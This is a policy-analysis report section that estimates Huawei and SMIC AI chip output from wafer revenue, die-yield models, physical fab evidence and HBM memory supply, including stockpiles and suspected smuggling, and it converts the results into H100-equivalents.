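
### Testing the estimates against revenue

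SMIC's revenue limits how many expensive wafers it can have sold. In the first half of 2026, SMIC earned $5.2 billion from wafers and shipped the equivalent of 2.39 million 300 mm wafers. It does not publish a price for 7 nm wafers, so the table uses an assumed price of $10,000, a little above TSMC's overall average of $8,940.

| Advanced wafers sold per month | Revenue from them in six months | Share of wafer revenue | Average price of SMIC's other wafers |
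| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | $1.2 billion | 23% | $1,760 |
| 45,000 | $2.7 billion | 52% | $1,180 |
| 60,000 | $3.6 billion | 69% | $790 |

The last row uses the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. For comparison, Eastland reports that SMIC's average price rose 28.6 per cent in 2022 to $949 per 8-inch equivalent, so the average in 2021, when SMIC sold few 7 nm chips, was about $1,660 per 300 mm wafer. At 20,000 advanced wafers a month, SMIC's other wafers would have sold for slightly more than $1,660. At 60,000, they would have sold for less than half that, which is hard to believe when SMIC was raising prices and could not meet demand.

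The middle row would be plausible if advanced wafers sold for less. At $6,000 each, selling 45,000 a month would leave an average price of about $1,690 for SMIC's other wafers. However, industry sources cited by the Financial Times put SMIC's 7 nm and 5 nm prices 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware. At that premium, a SMIC price of $6,000 would mean TSMC charged only about $4,000 for comparable wafers, less than half its overall average. This suggests that SMIC sold closer to 20,000 advanced wafers a month than 45,000 in early 2026, even if its tools could have processed more, but it isn't proof because SMIC may give Huawei a special price.

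The accounts also help in judging whether targets are realistic. Nikkei's sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, which would mean adding more than 80,000. Zhao expected SMIC's *total* capacity to grow by about 40,000 wafers of 300 mm a month during 2026. At that pace, SMIC would need two years even if every new wafer were advanced. It could go faster by converting older lines to advanced production, which would not change its total capacity. Other companies might also contribute. Nikkei Asia reports that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has joined the effort with technical help from Huawei.

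### Permits, satellite images, power and water

Physical evidence can show that a fab exists and roughly how busy it might be, even if its owner publishes nothing.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction permits and environmental assessments | The planned building, and sometimes its planned wafer capacity and use of chemicals | Whether the owner ever installs that capacity, and on which process |
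| Satellite images | The building's area, the dates of construction, and nearby substations, gas tanks and other fabs | Which tools are inside and whether they work |
| Electricity supply | An upper limit on activity | How much goes to air filtering and cooling, which run even when the fab has few wafers |
| Water supply | Roughly how much wafer cleaning the fab can do | How much water the fab recycles, and how many wafers it cleans |

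A fab's area does not reveal which node it produces, because 28 nm and 7 nm chips need similar cleanrooms and many of the same tools. Multi-patterning would reduce the wafer output of a fab that converted from 28 nm to 7 nm, but the building would look the same from above.

Power has the same ambiguity. A fab that draws 50 megawatts on average uses about 36 million kilowatt-hours a month. If, for illustration, a 28 nm wafer needed 1,000 kilowatt-hours and a multi-patterned 7 nm wafer needed 1,800, the fab could be making 36,000 of the first or 20,000 of the second. An analyst could use the power figure to reject a claim of 100,000 wafers a month, but would need other evidence, such as the fab's tool purchases or a finished chip, to tell which chips it makes.

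Satellite images are most useful for showing which facilities are close together. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel and colleagues used them to locate two fabs that were free to import most foreign equipment. One, owned by the start-up Pengjin, was under construction across the street from PengXinWei (PXW), an advanced-logic company on the US Entity List. The other, owned by Pensun, was next to an SMIC fab in Shenzhen. The images suggest that these neighbours could easily share tools or wafers, but do not show whether they did.

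### Fabs linked to Huawei

Patel and colleagues place Pengjin, Pensun and PXW in a network of fabs that Huawei controls. They based this partly on a corporate family tree they describe as incomplete. Nikkei Asia uses the looser term "Huawei-linked" for PXW and for Dongguan Guangmao, a company founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan. Huawei did not answer Nikkei's questions. Ownership doesn't matter for estimating total Chinese capacity, but a ban on supplying Huawei may apply to a fab only if Huawei controls it or receives its chips.

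The node is also in dispute. According to the CSIS sources quoted by Wccftech, Pensun and another company, SiEn, told American toolmakers they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. But they bought the kinds of tools that SMIC needs for 7 nm. Pengjin describes itself as a maker of gallium nitride chips, which typically handle power or radio signals and have much coarser features than AI chips. If it bought immersion scanners, that would be good evidence that the description was false or that the tools were for someone else. Nikkei's sources said Dongguan Guangmao aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

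Patel and colleagues estimated that the whole network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. IAPS estimates that equipping one new fab costs roughly $7 billion to $16 billion, so a year of such spending would equip about one fab at the low end of that range. The $7.3 billion also includes spending by the network's memory, packaging and power-chip companies, which the estimate does not separate from spending by the advanced-logic fabs.

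These fabs have probably added little to AI chip output so far. *China aims to triple AI chip output* (Tomás, 2025) cited a Financial Times report that a fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of 2025, with two more to follow. In early 2026, Nikkei still described PXW as a base for research and pilot lines. That August, Tom's Hardware called SMIC the only Chinese contract chipmaker mass-producing 7 nm-class logic. A low estimate for 2026 can therefore assume no output from the Huawei-linked fabs, but a high estimate should include some, because a pilot line can grow within a year if the tools are already in the building.

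### Whether a fab could be hidden

A chipmaker would struggle to hide a whole advanced fab, because the fab needs a large building, a strong power supply and hundreds of machines, many of them imported. It also needs constant deliveries of special materials, and SemiAnalysis notes that SMIC still depends on foreign countries for chemicals that only one supplier makes. Every exposure requires a fresh coat of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, so unexplained sales of the grades used in immersion scanners would be a warning sign. Journalists and analysts found the Huawei-linked fabs within a few years of their founding, though nobody knows how many others they missed.

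Hiding an advanced process inside a known fab is much easier, and SMIC has done it. In July 2022 TechInsights disclosed that SMIC had been shipping 7 nm chips for bitcoin mining for about a year, according to DigiTimes. SMIC had not announced the process, and it made the chips with equipment meant for 14 nm. In SEMI's data, as presented by Caines and colleagues, SMIC's first capacity in that class appears in early 2022, at least six months after the shipments began. The change came to light because someone obtained a chip and opened it. Satellite images and electricity bills would not have revealed it.

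SMIC could now hide such a line even more easily. An undeclared 5,000 wafers a month would be 1 per cent of its capacity, too little to notice in its accounts. Even at ten working dies per wafer, the line would make 600,000 dies a year, more than a third of Huawei's target for 2026. Unless they could inspect the fab, outsiders would have to look for those dies in the chips that Huawei sells.

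## Converting wafers into a number of AI chips

The wafer estimates above tested Huawei's target of 1.6 million logic dies by assuming only ten working dies per wafer. To get a better figure, an analyst works out how many dies fit on a wafer, how many of them work and how many go into each chip:

chips = wafers × share for AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

The example in this section is 20,000 wafers a month, all for Huawei's AI chips. The number of chips depends heavily on which one Huawei makes. Each of the two logic dies in the Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, measures about 665 mm². The Ascend 950, which entered mass production in early 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each. Both areas come from Epoch AI, a research group that has modelled Huawei's output.

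### Dies per wafer

Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some silicon at the edge goes to waste. A common approximation is

dies per wafer = π × d² ÷ (4 × A) − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second removes the incomplete dies around the rim. For a 300 mm wafer and a 400 mm² die, this gives 176.7 − 33.3, or 143 dies. For a 665 mm² die it gives 106.3 − 25.8, or 80.

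The result is slightly too high because the formula ignores the narrow lanes where the saw cuts and the unusable outer few millimetres of the wafer. Morgan Stanley counted 78 dies of the 910C's type per wafer, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The die's area is also uncertain. TSMC made many of the early dies, and 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* suggests that SMIC's version is probably closer to 700 mm², which would reduce the count to 76.

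### A simple model of yield

If defects land on the wafer at random, the chance that a die has none is

yield = exp(−A × D)

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a 137 mm² die, by assuming that 70 per cent of the dies work. The defect density is then −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 per cm². The table applies the same density to the AI chips.

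| | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area of each die | 400 mm² | 665 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 80 |
| Die yield | 35% | 18% |
| Working dies per wafer | 50 | 14 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 25 | 7 |
| Chips a month from 20,000 wafers, before packaging losses | 500,000 | 140,000 |

The 910C's die is 66 per cent larger than the 950's, and a wafer yields 72 per cent fewer working dies because fewer fit and each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch thinks this is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies as it came to rely on SMIC. If Huawei had put all the 950's logic on a single 800 mm² die, only about 8 of the 65 dies on each wafer would work, giving about 8 chips per wafer instead of 25.

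The number of dies in a 950 is also uncertain. Epoch bases its count on a purported image of the 950PR, one of the chip's two versions. Before the launch, the investor newsletter Convequity wrote in *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* that it expected the 950PR to have a single compute die. A single 400 mm² die would double the estimate of 500,000 chips a month, while a single 800 mm² die would reduce it by two-thirds.

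The calculation divides the number of working dies by two because each chip uses two dies, and a packager can test dies first and mount only the ones that work. If it mounted untested dies in pairs, both would work in about one pair in eight (0.35 × 0.35). Some chips still fail during assembly, and each failure wastes two good dies and the memory. Epoch uses a packaging yield of 80 per cent, which would reduce monthly output to 400,000 Ascend 950s or 112,000 910Cs.

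On these figures, Huawei's 1.6 million dies would take about 2,700 wafers a month if all were for the 950, or 9,500 if all were for the 910C.

### What the model leaves out

Real defects tend to cluster, for example where a particle has scratched the wafer. Clustering leaves more dies untouched for the same total number of defects. A standard formula that allows for this is

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

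where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, and the phone die still at 70 per cent, the 950's die yield rises from 35 to 41 per cent and the 910C's from 18 to 26. That gives 21 working 910C dies per wafer instead of 14. An analyst who extrapolates from a phone chip with the simple formula will therefore probably underestimate the yield of large dies.

Some dies fail for reasons other than random defects. A badly aligned exposure can ruin a whole region of the wafer, whatever the size of the dies. Other dies have no defect but run too slowly or need too much voltage, as Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports on a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a phone processor made on the same N+3 process as the 950. It concludes that SMIC reached the density of TSMC's N6 process but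 sacrificed some process control to do so. Two of the chip's three types of processor core could not hold their rated top speed, although the cause might have been heat or power rather than manufacturing.

Salvaging faulty dies raises the number of usable chips. An AI die consists largely of repeated computing cores, so its designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slower version. At 0.26 defects per cm², a 910C die has 1.7 defects on average, and 31 per cent of dies have exactly one. If 60 per cent of those single defects (an illustrative share) fell in a core that Huawei could switch off, the proportion of usable dies would double from 18 to 36 per cent.

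### Reported yields

SMIC does not publish its yields, and the figures in the press conflict. Asia Financial's *Four of five Huawei AI chips defective as US sanctions bite* gives an estimate by the market research firm TrendForce. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) and Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* both relay a Financial Times report. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) gives an estimate by the Japanese securities firm Mizuho. The last column of the table shows the defect density each yield would imply for a 665 mm² die under the simple model.

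| Who reported the yield | What it covers | Yield | Implied defects per cm² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrendForce, before the 910C's launch | 910B, which uses one die of the 910C's type | 20% | 0.24 |
| Financial Times, February 2025 | Huawei's latest AI chips | Nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier | 0.14 |
| Mizuho, May 2025 | 910C | About 30% | 0.18 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 910B in 2025 | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | 0.18, falling to 0.05 |
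| Bloomberg, late 2025 | The largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer | About 20% | Die area unknown |

The rise from 20 to 40 per cent could be real progress, but the banks' lower figures came later. The figures may measure different things. If Mizuho's 30 per cent refers to finished chips and a fifth of working dies fail in packaging, the die yield is 37.5 per cent, close to the Financial Times figure. Salvaged dies could also explain the gap, since some sources may count them as working. The Financial Times figure came from unnamed industry sources, and Zafar got Morgan Stanley's from a snippet on social media.

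The 18 per cent yield in the worked example is slightly below all the reported yields, so 0.26 defects per cm² is probably pessimistic for the 910C, which SMIC makes on its older N+2 process. It may be optimistic for the 950, because that chip uses N+3, which is newer and harder to run, and TechInsights expected low yields from N+3 on large dies. But in May, TechInsights said in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that smaller dies with advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields, and Huawei took that approach with the 950.

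Estimates of chip output vary very widely with defect density and the number of wafers SMIC allocates to Ascend. In the next table, the lower figure in each range is for 5,000 wafers a month and the higher is for 20,000, both before packaging losses.

| Defects per cm² | Working 950 dies per wafer | Million 950s a year | Working 910C dies per wafer | Million 910Cs a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
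| 0.10 | 96 | 2.9–11.5 | 41 | 1.2–4.9 |
| 0.18 | 70 | 2.1–8.4 | 24 | 0.7–2.9 |
| 0.26 | 50 | 1.5–6.0 | 14 | 0.4–1.7 |
| 0.40 | 29 | 0.9–3.5 | 6 | 0.2–0.7 |

Epoch's median estimate, based on memory supply rather than wafers, is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026. If they were all 950s, SMIC could make them from about 6,000 wafers a month at 0.26 defects per cm², allowing for packaging losses.

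### Checking published figures

Multiplying through the steps from wafers to chips can expose mistakes in published estimates. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that 20,000 wafers a month would make "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, those wafers would make only 1.6 million a month even if every die worked. 3DTested's version, several million a year, is more plausible.

3DTested also says that SemiAnalysis, which published Patel's forecast, claimed Huawei could get over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave half its advanced output to Ascend at a yield below 50 per cent. SemiAnalysis forecast 60,000 wafers a month for 2026, so half of a quarter's output would be 90,000 wafers. Those wafers would hold 7.2 million dies, of which fewer than 3.6 million would work.

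Estimates of SMIC's Ascend die production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000 wafers a month, with 78 dies per wafer and a 30 per cent yield, would give 2.0 million. JP Morgan expected only 600,000 to 650,000 dies, counted as if each measured 700 mm².

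Morgan Stanley's revenue forecast for 2025 implies fewer dies than its 30 per cent yield figure does. Zafar gives the forecast as RMB 58.5 million, which must mean billion, since RMB 58.5 million would buy only 1,170 chips at the bank's price of RMB 50,000 each. RMB 58.5 billion would buy 1.17 million, which implies an average yield of 18 per cent. Zafar describes 30 per cent as the yield expected by the end of the year, so the bank may have assumed a lower average for the year. If so, applying the year-end yield to the whole year's wafers would overstate output by about two-thirds.

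### Sharing wafers with phones and other chips

Phone processors compete with AI chips for SMIC's advanced wafers. At 0.26 defects per cm², one wafer yields about 320 processors the size of the Kirin 9020, 25 Ascend 950s, or seven 910Cs. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that SMIC gave a relatively small share of its wafers to Ascend because phone processors made better business sense.

Phone sales roughly indicate how many wafers Huawei could redirect to AI chips. Huawei said in October 2026 that it had shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). At 320 processors per wafer, those products needed about 310,000 wafers, or 8,000 to 9,000 a month over three years. The same wafers could have made about 2.6 million Ascend 950s a year before packaging losses.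 The real wafer count may be lower, because some Kirin chips are smaller than the 9020.

Newer phones use more silicon. *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026), a Russian report on photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro, describes two stacked dies of about 121 mm² each, reportedly one made on N+3 and the other on N+2. Making this processor for ten million phones a year would take about 4,300 wafers a month even if no stacks failed in assembly, compared with 2,600 for the Kirin 9020. Huawei reportedly uses it only in its most expensive models. Phones could therefore be using more wafers even if sales hold steady.

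Cambricon also depends on SMIC and wants to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two most advanced models. If each of those 300,000 chips used one die of the 910C's size, making them at a 20 per cent yield would take about 1,600 wafers a month. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for N+2 wafers could sharply limit the company's plans.

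The share of SMIC's output that goes to AI chips also depends on what Chinese firms can still buy from TSMC. Patel and colleagues note that TSMC makes processors for the phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi. They also believe Huawei has obtained data-centre processors and network switch chips from TSMC through shell companies. If export enforcement closed those routes, SMIC would have to make more of these chips and might have fewer wafers left for Ascend.

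Published estimates of how much capacity goes to AI chips vary as much as yield estimates do. Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025 would be 16 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity if that capacity was 45,000 wafers a month, but more than 35 per cent if it was under 20,000. The bank expected AI chips to use at most 18,000 wafers a month by 2027.

### The lag from wafer to chip

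JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a bare wafer into finished Ascend chips. According to 3DTested, that is six months for the wafer and two for packaging and module assembly. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm-class wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging, or four to just over five months in total. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* compares SMIC's eight months with about three at TSMC, but those two figures don't cover the same work.

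A longer production cycle delays growth in output but does not reduce a steady rate. If a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and each takes six months, it has 120,000 in progress and still finishes 20,000 a month. But with an eight-month lag, a calendar year's chips come from wafers started from May of the previous year through April, rather than from September through August as in the four-month estimate above. If SMIC started 7,000 Ascend wafers a month throughout 2025 and 14,000 a month from January 2026, the chips finished in 2026 would come from 112,000 wafers. An analyst who counted the wafers started in 2026 would get 168,000, which is 50 per cent too many.

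The wafers in progress would also hide the first effects of a new restriction. If SMIC had 120,000 Ascend 950 wafers in progress and stopped starting new ones, it could still finish enough dies for 3 million chips over the following six months.

### Stored dies

Huawei can also make chips from its stockpile of TSMC dies, which it obtained through a shell company in breach of US controls. Patel and colleagues put the number of dies at more than 2.9 million. Government officials told CSIS it was more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

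The purchase price, which Epoch estimates at about $500 million for the 7 nm wafers, gives a rough check on the number of working dies. At TSMC's recent average of $8,940 per wafer, that would buy about 56,000 wafers, holding 4.5 million dies. The yield would be 65 per cent if 2.9 million dies worked and 45 per cent if 2 million did. The higher yield seems more likely for a mature TSMC process, though TSMC's price for these wafers may have differed from its average.

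To find out how many dies remain, an analyst can keep a running balance:

stock at year's end = stock at start + dies made − dies used

Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. At an 80 per cent packaging yield, these chips used about 630,000 dies in 2024 and 1.8 million in 2025. Subtracting both from the 2.9 million dies assumed to have come from TSMC leaves about 450,000. Adding SMIC's 2025 production brings the stock to about 1.1 million dies on JP Morgan's estimate, or 2.9 million on Patel and colleagues'. Neither total includes anything SMIC made in 2024. If TSMC supplied only 2 million dies, both totals would be 900,000 lower.

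Epoch expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would need about 1.1 million dies. Huawei might have enough dies in stock to need no new 910C wafers this year. Shipments can also be lower than die production; for example, Patel and colleagues expected a memory shortage to leave some of SMIC's dies unused in 2025. A cap on wafer starts, unlike a cap on finished chips, would not cover stored dies, so the analyst would need to estimate how many there were on the day the cap began.

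### H100-equivalents

In a simple count of chips, a 910C and a 950 are equal, although the newer 950 is slower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* pointed out that the 2026 chip on Huawei's own roadmap would be less powerful than the company's best existing one. To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

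The 910C is rated at 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H100 at 989 trillion, so a 910C counts as 0.81 of an H100. The 950 cannot match that. It performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100, and counts as 0.51. Epoch's forecast for 2026 consists of 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s:

430,000 × 0.81 + 1,070,000 × 0.51 = about 890,000 H100-equivalents

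Epoch's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

Chip counts also overstate Huawei's growth. Epoch estimates that its output rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, an increase of 88 per cent. If a 910B has half the speed of a 910C, the 2025 shipments that Patel and colleagues describe had the computing power of about 590,000 H100s, and Huawei's total computing power grows by only about 50 per cent.

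But the slower chip makes better use of scarce wafers. At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer used for the 950 gives 25 chips with the combined computing power of about 13 H100s, while a wafer used for the 910C gives seven chips that together match about 6. The 950 would keep its advantage until N+3 had about 0.46 defects per cm², nearly twice the density assumed here for N+2. SMIC's wafers can therefore provide more total computing power even as speed per chip falls.

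Analysts have to compare chip speeds in the same number format. The 950 can perform 2,000 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format, which the H100 does not support. Comparing that speed with the H100's 8-bit speed would make the two chips look equal. Total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, avoids this problem because the 950 scores 8,000 in either format, about half the H100's figure.

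H100-equivalents measure only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. Epoch thinks Huawei's less mature software probably makes its chips perform worse in practice than their rating. The rating also leaves out memory speed. The 950DT, the other version of the 950, uses the same logic dies as the 950PR and has the same rating, but it moves data to and from memory two and a half times as fast. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over to generate an answer, so a 950DT could serve many more users than a 950PR.

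## Checking the estimate against memory supply

SMIC's wafers could supply far more logic dies than Huawei can turn into chips, because every AI chip also needs memory and a place on a packaging line. A surplus of one input can't replace another, so the scarcest one sets the limit. The number of finished chips is at most the packaging yield multiplied by the smallest of these:

- logic dies ÷ dies per chip
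- memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- the number of chips that the packaging lines can assemble

The best indicator of chip output is the one that measures the scarcest input. If SMIC made enough dies for 6 million Ascend 950s a year, as it might with 20,000 wafers a month, but Huawei could get memory for only 1 million, doubling SMIC's yield would not increase output. An estimate based on even a perfect count of SMIC's wafers would be six times too high.

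### Finding the scarcest input

Most evidence points to HBM as the main constraint on Chinese AI chip production. Patel and colleagues, who expected Huawei to run short of HBM, noted in September 2025 that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax its HBM controls but had not asked for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025) also called HBM the main bottleneck.

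Memory prices are another clue. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, cites a broker in Shenzhen who said that the Chinese price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Memory has become more expensive everywhere, so the gap between Chinese and foreign prices is more informative than the rise itself. A worldwide shortage raises both prices, while an effective export control raises only the Chinese one. Reuters' sources put the Chinese grey-market price at several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

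The price of finished chips is less useful, because demand can also raise it. Huawei raised its indicated price for the 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to above 250,000 yuan. But the price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, also rose by about a third during 2026. Tom's Hardware attributed an earlier part of that rise to orders from companies that wanted to run DeepSeek's V4 model.

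The scarcest input can differ between countries. Outside China, 3 nm wafers and advanced packaging were in especially short supply in early 2026, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. Nvidia had reserved large quantities of both, and of HBM, while late component deliveries held back growth at rivals such as Google.

### The imported stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that China imported 13 million stacks of HBM before the American control took effect. An Ascend 910C uses eight, so the stockpile could supply

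13 million ÷ 8 = about 1.6 million chips

That assumes no losses in packaging. If a fifth of the chips failed, the same memory would yield 1.3 million.

Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million of those stacks, and 7 million arrived in December 2024, between the announcement of the control and the deadline for compliance. At eight stacks each, that month's imports were enough for 875,000 Ascend 910C chips, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2025. Some buyers would have ordered earlier without that gap, so the delay probably added somewhat fewer than 7 million stacks to total imports.

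The new rule did not yet apply to exporters, but sales that reached Huawei may have broken the older rules. Patel and colleagues believe that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei.

The rule covers HBM2E, the generation that made up most of the stockpile, though they also write that it covered only more advanced memory. An HBM2E stack carries up to about 460 gigabytes per second on roughly 110 mm², or about 4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which is twice the legal threshold. An analyst who followed their description would wrongly treat HBM2E shipments in 2025 as exempt.

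The size of the stockpile provides a test for later breaches. If Huawei had obtained all 13 million stacks and wasted none, any 910C beyond the first 1.6 million would have needed other memory. Published estimates of Ascend production are still below that level, so the number of chips alone does not show that any HBM arrived after the deadline.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The H100-equivalents in each row below are calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

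| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

The largest figure is Huawei's reported production target for the 950PR rather than a measurement of memory. Epoch AI checked only that CXMT was making enough ordinary memory for hundreds of thousands of chips. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but this is weak confirmation because half the total comes from Huawei's own plans.

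The 910C figure comes from a running balance of the stockpile, in which the deductions allow for a packaging yield of 80 per cent:

| Step | Million stacks |
| --- | --- |
| Stacks imported before the control | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80 per cent | 10.4 |
| Less stacks used in 300,000 910Bs, at four each | −1.5 |
| Less stacks used in 610,000 910Cs, at eight each | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

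At eight stacks per chip and the same yield, 2.8 million stacks make 280,000 chips. The other 150,000 come from smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

The balance subtracts one large number from another, so small errors in either can change the result a lot. The figure of 280,000 would fall to 150,000 if Huawei got 70 per cent of the stockpile, and rise to 410,000 if it got 90 per cent. The result also depends on the period covered. Epoch AI deducts only the chips made in late 2024 and 2025. If all the Ascends that Patel and colleagues counted for 2024 were 910Bs that also drew on the stockpile, the same method would leave enough for only about 60,000 910Cs.

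Huawei may hope to make more than 430,000. TrendForce, citing EE Times China, reported a plan for about 600,000 910Cs and 1.6 million Ascend "units" in 2026. At an 80 per cent packaging yield, those 910Cs would need 6 million memory stacks, more than twice the number remaining in the table. The 1.6 million is probably the target for logic dies that Fedasiuk and Torres cite, mistaken for a number of chips.

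### Chinese HBM

The figure of 240,000 chips depends on how fast CXMT moves wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026. They put CXMT's yield at 35 per cent for the memory dies and 70 per cent for stacking them, or about 25 per cent overall.

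A rough version of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Starting 30,000 wafers a month all year would mean 360,000 wafers. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the rate reached in December and allows five months from wafer to finished chip, and says that these two adjustments reduce output by a factor of four. That leaves about 90,000 wafers.
2. A wafer holds about 550 memory dies of 115 mm², the approximate footprint of a stack. At a 35 per cent yield, 193 of them work, enough for 24 stacks of eight dies. About 17 of those stacks survive stacking.
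3. The 90,000 wafers therefore give about 1.5 million stacks. Huawei gets 75 per cent of them, plus a further tenth of CXMT's output from XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, for a total of 1.3 million.
4. The 950DT uses four stacks, so at an 80 per cent packaging yield Huawei can make about 260,000 chips.

This figure is close to the published 240,000, but it uses many of the same assumptions. Epoch AI takes both CXMT's wafer numbers and the estimate of 13 million imported stacks from SemiAnalysis, so agreement between the two groups is not independent confirmation.

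The timing of the increase is the weakest part of this calculation. If CXMT started the increase three months late, the wafers available for 2026 chips would fall by about a third. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume in late November, and nobody had confirmed production on XMC's line. Unless CXMT or an undisclosed supplier had already shipped more than a million stacks by then, the figure of 240,000 is too high.

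According to finanzen.net's *Huawei-Aktie*, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, or at least half of the 320,000 in the estimate. The plan shows demand for the chips, but it doesn't confirm the estimate, because an order doesn't show that Huawei has delivered them.

### Inferring smuggling from sales revenue

Smugglers don't publish figures, so Epoch AI uses the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung memory. Analysts suspect, but have not proved, that sharp increases in the companies' monthly revenue came from restricted HBM bound for China. The estimate treats all revenue above a normal baseline as smuggling:

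gigabytes smuggled = (revenue − baseline) ÷ price per gigabyte

Each finished 950DT uses up 120 gigabytes of memory on average, because it holds 96 and a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. The 80,000 chips for 2026 would therefore need 9.6 million gigabytes. If 80 per cent of the memory goes to Huawei, 12 million gigabytes would have to be sold in total, which at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte corresponds to about $180 million of extra revenue.

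Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative" and advises readers to treat it as a scenario. One weakness is the baseline, because distributors also sell ordinary memory, whose price has risen sharply. Wang and colleagues report that CXMT's average price rose by 63, 68 and 57 per cent in three successive quarters up to early 2026, which made it 4.3 times as high. A distributor with similar price rises would have more than quadrupled its revenue without selling any more memory, and the formula would count most of that revenue as smuggled HBM. Dividing revenue by a memory price index first would remove much of this error.

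The price of HBM is also uncertain. If the Shenzhen broker's $4,000 unit was a 24-gigabyte stack, it cost $167 per gigabyte, and $180 million would buy enough for only about 7,000 chips. That chip count is probably too low, since middlemen take much of the markup after the distributor has been paid. But $15 per gigabyte is not a cautious assumption, because a lower price raises the estimate of smuggled memory.

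The method also misses HBM that reaches China in other ways. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory, according to Stan, and their purchases may not go through either distributor. Companies can also change their behaviour once they know analysts are watching. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the distributors' revenue had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis publicised its suspicions, though they thought other channels might remain open.

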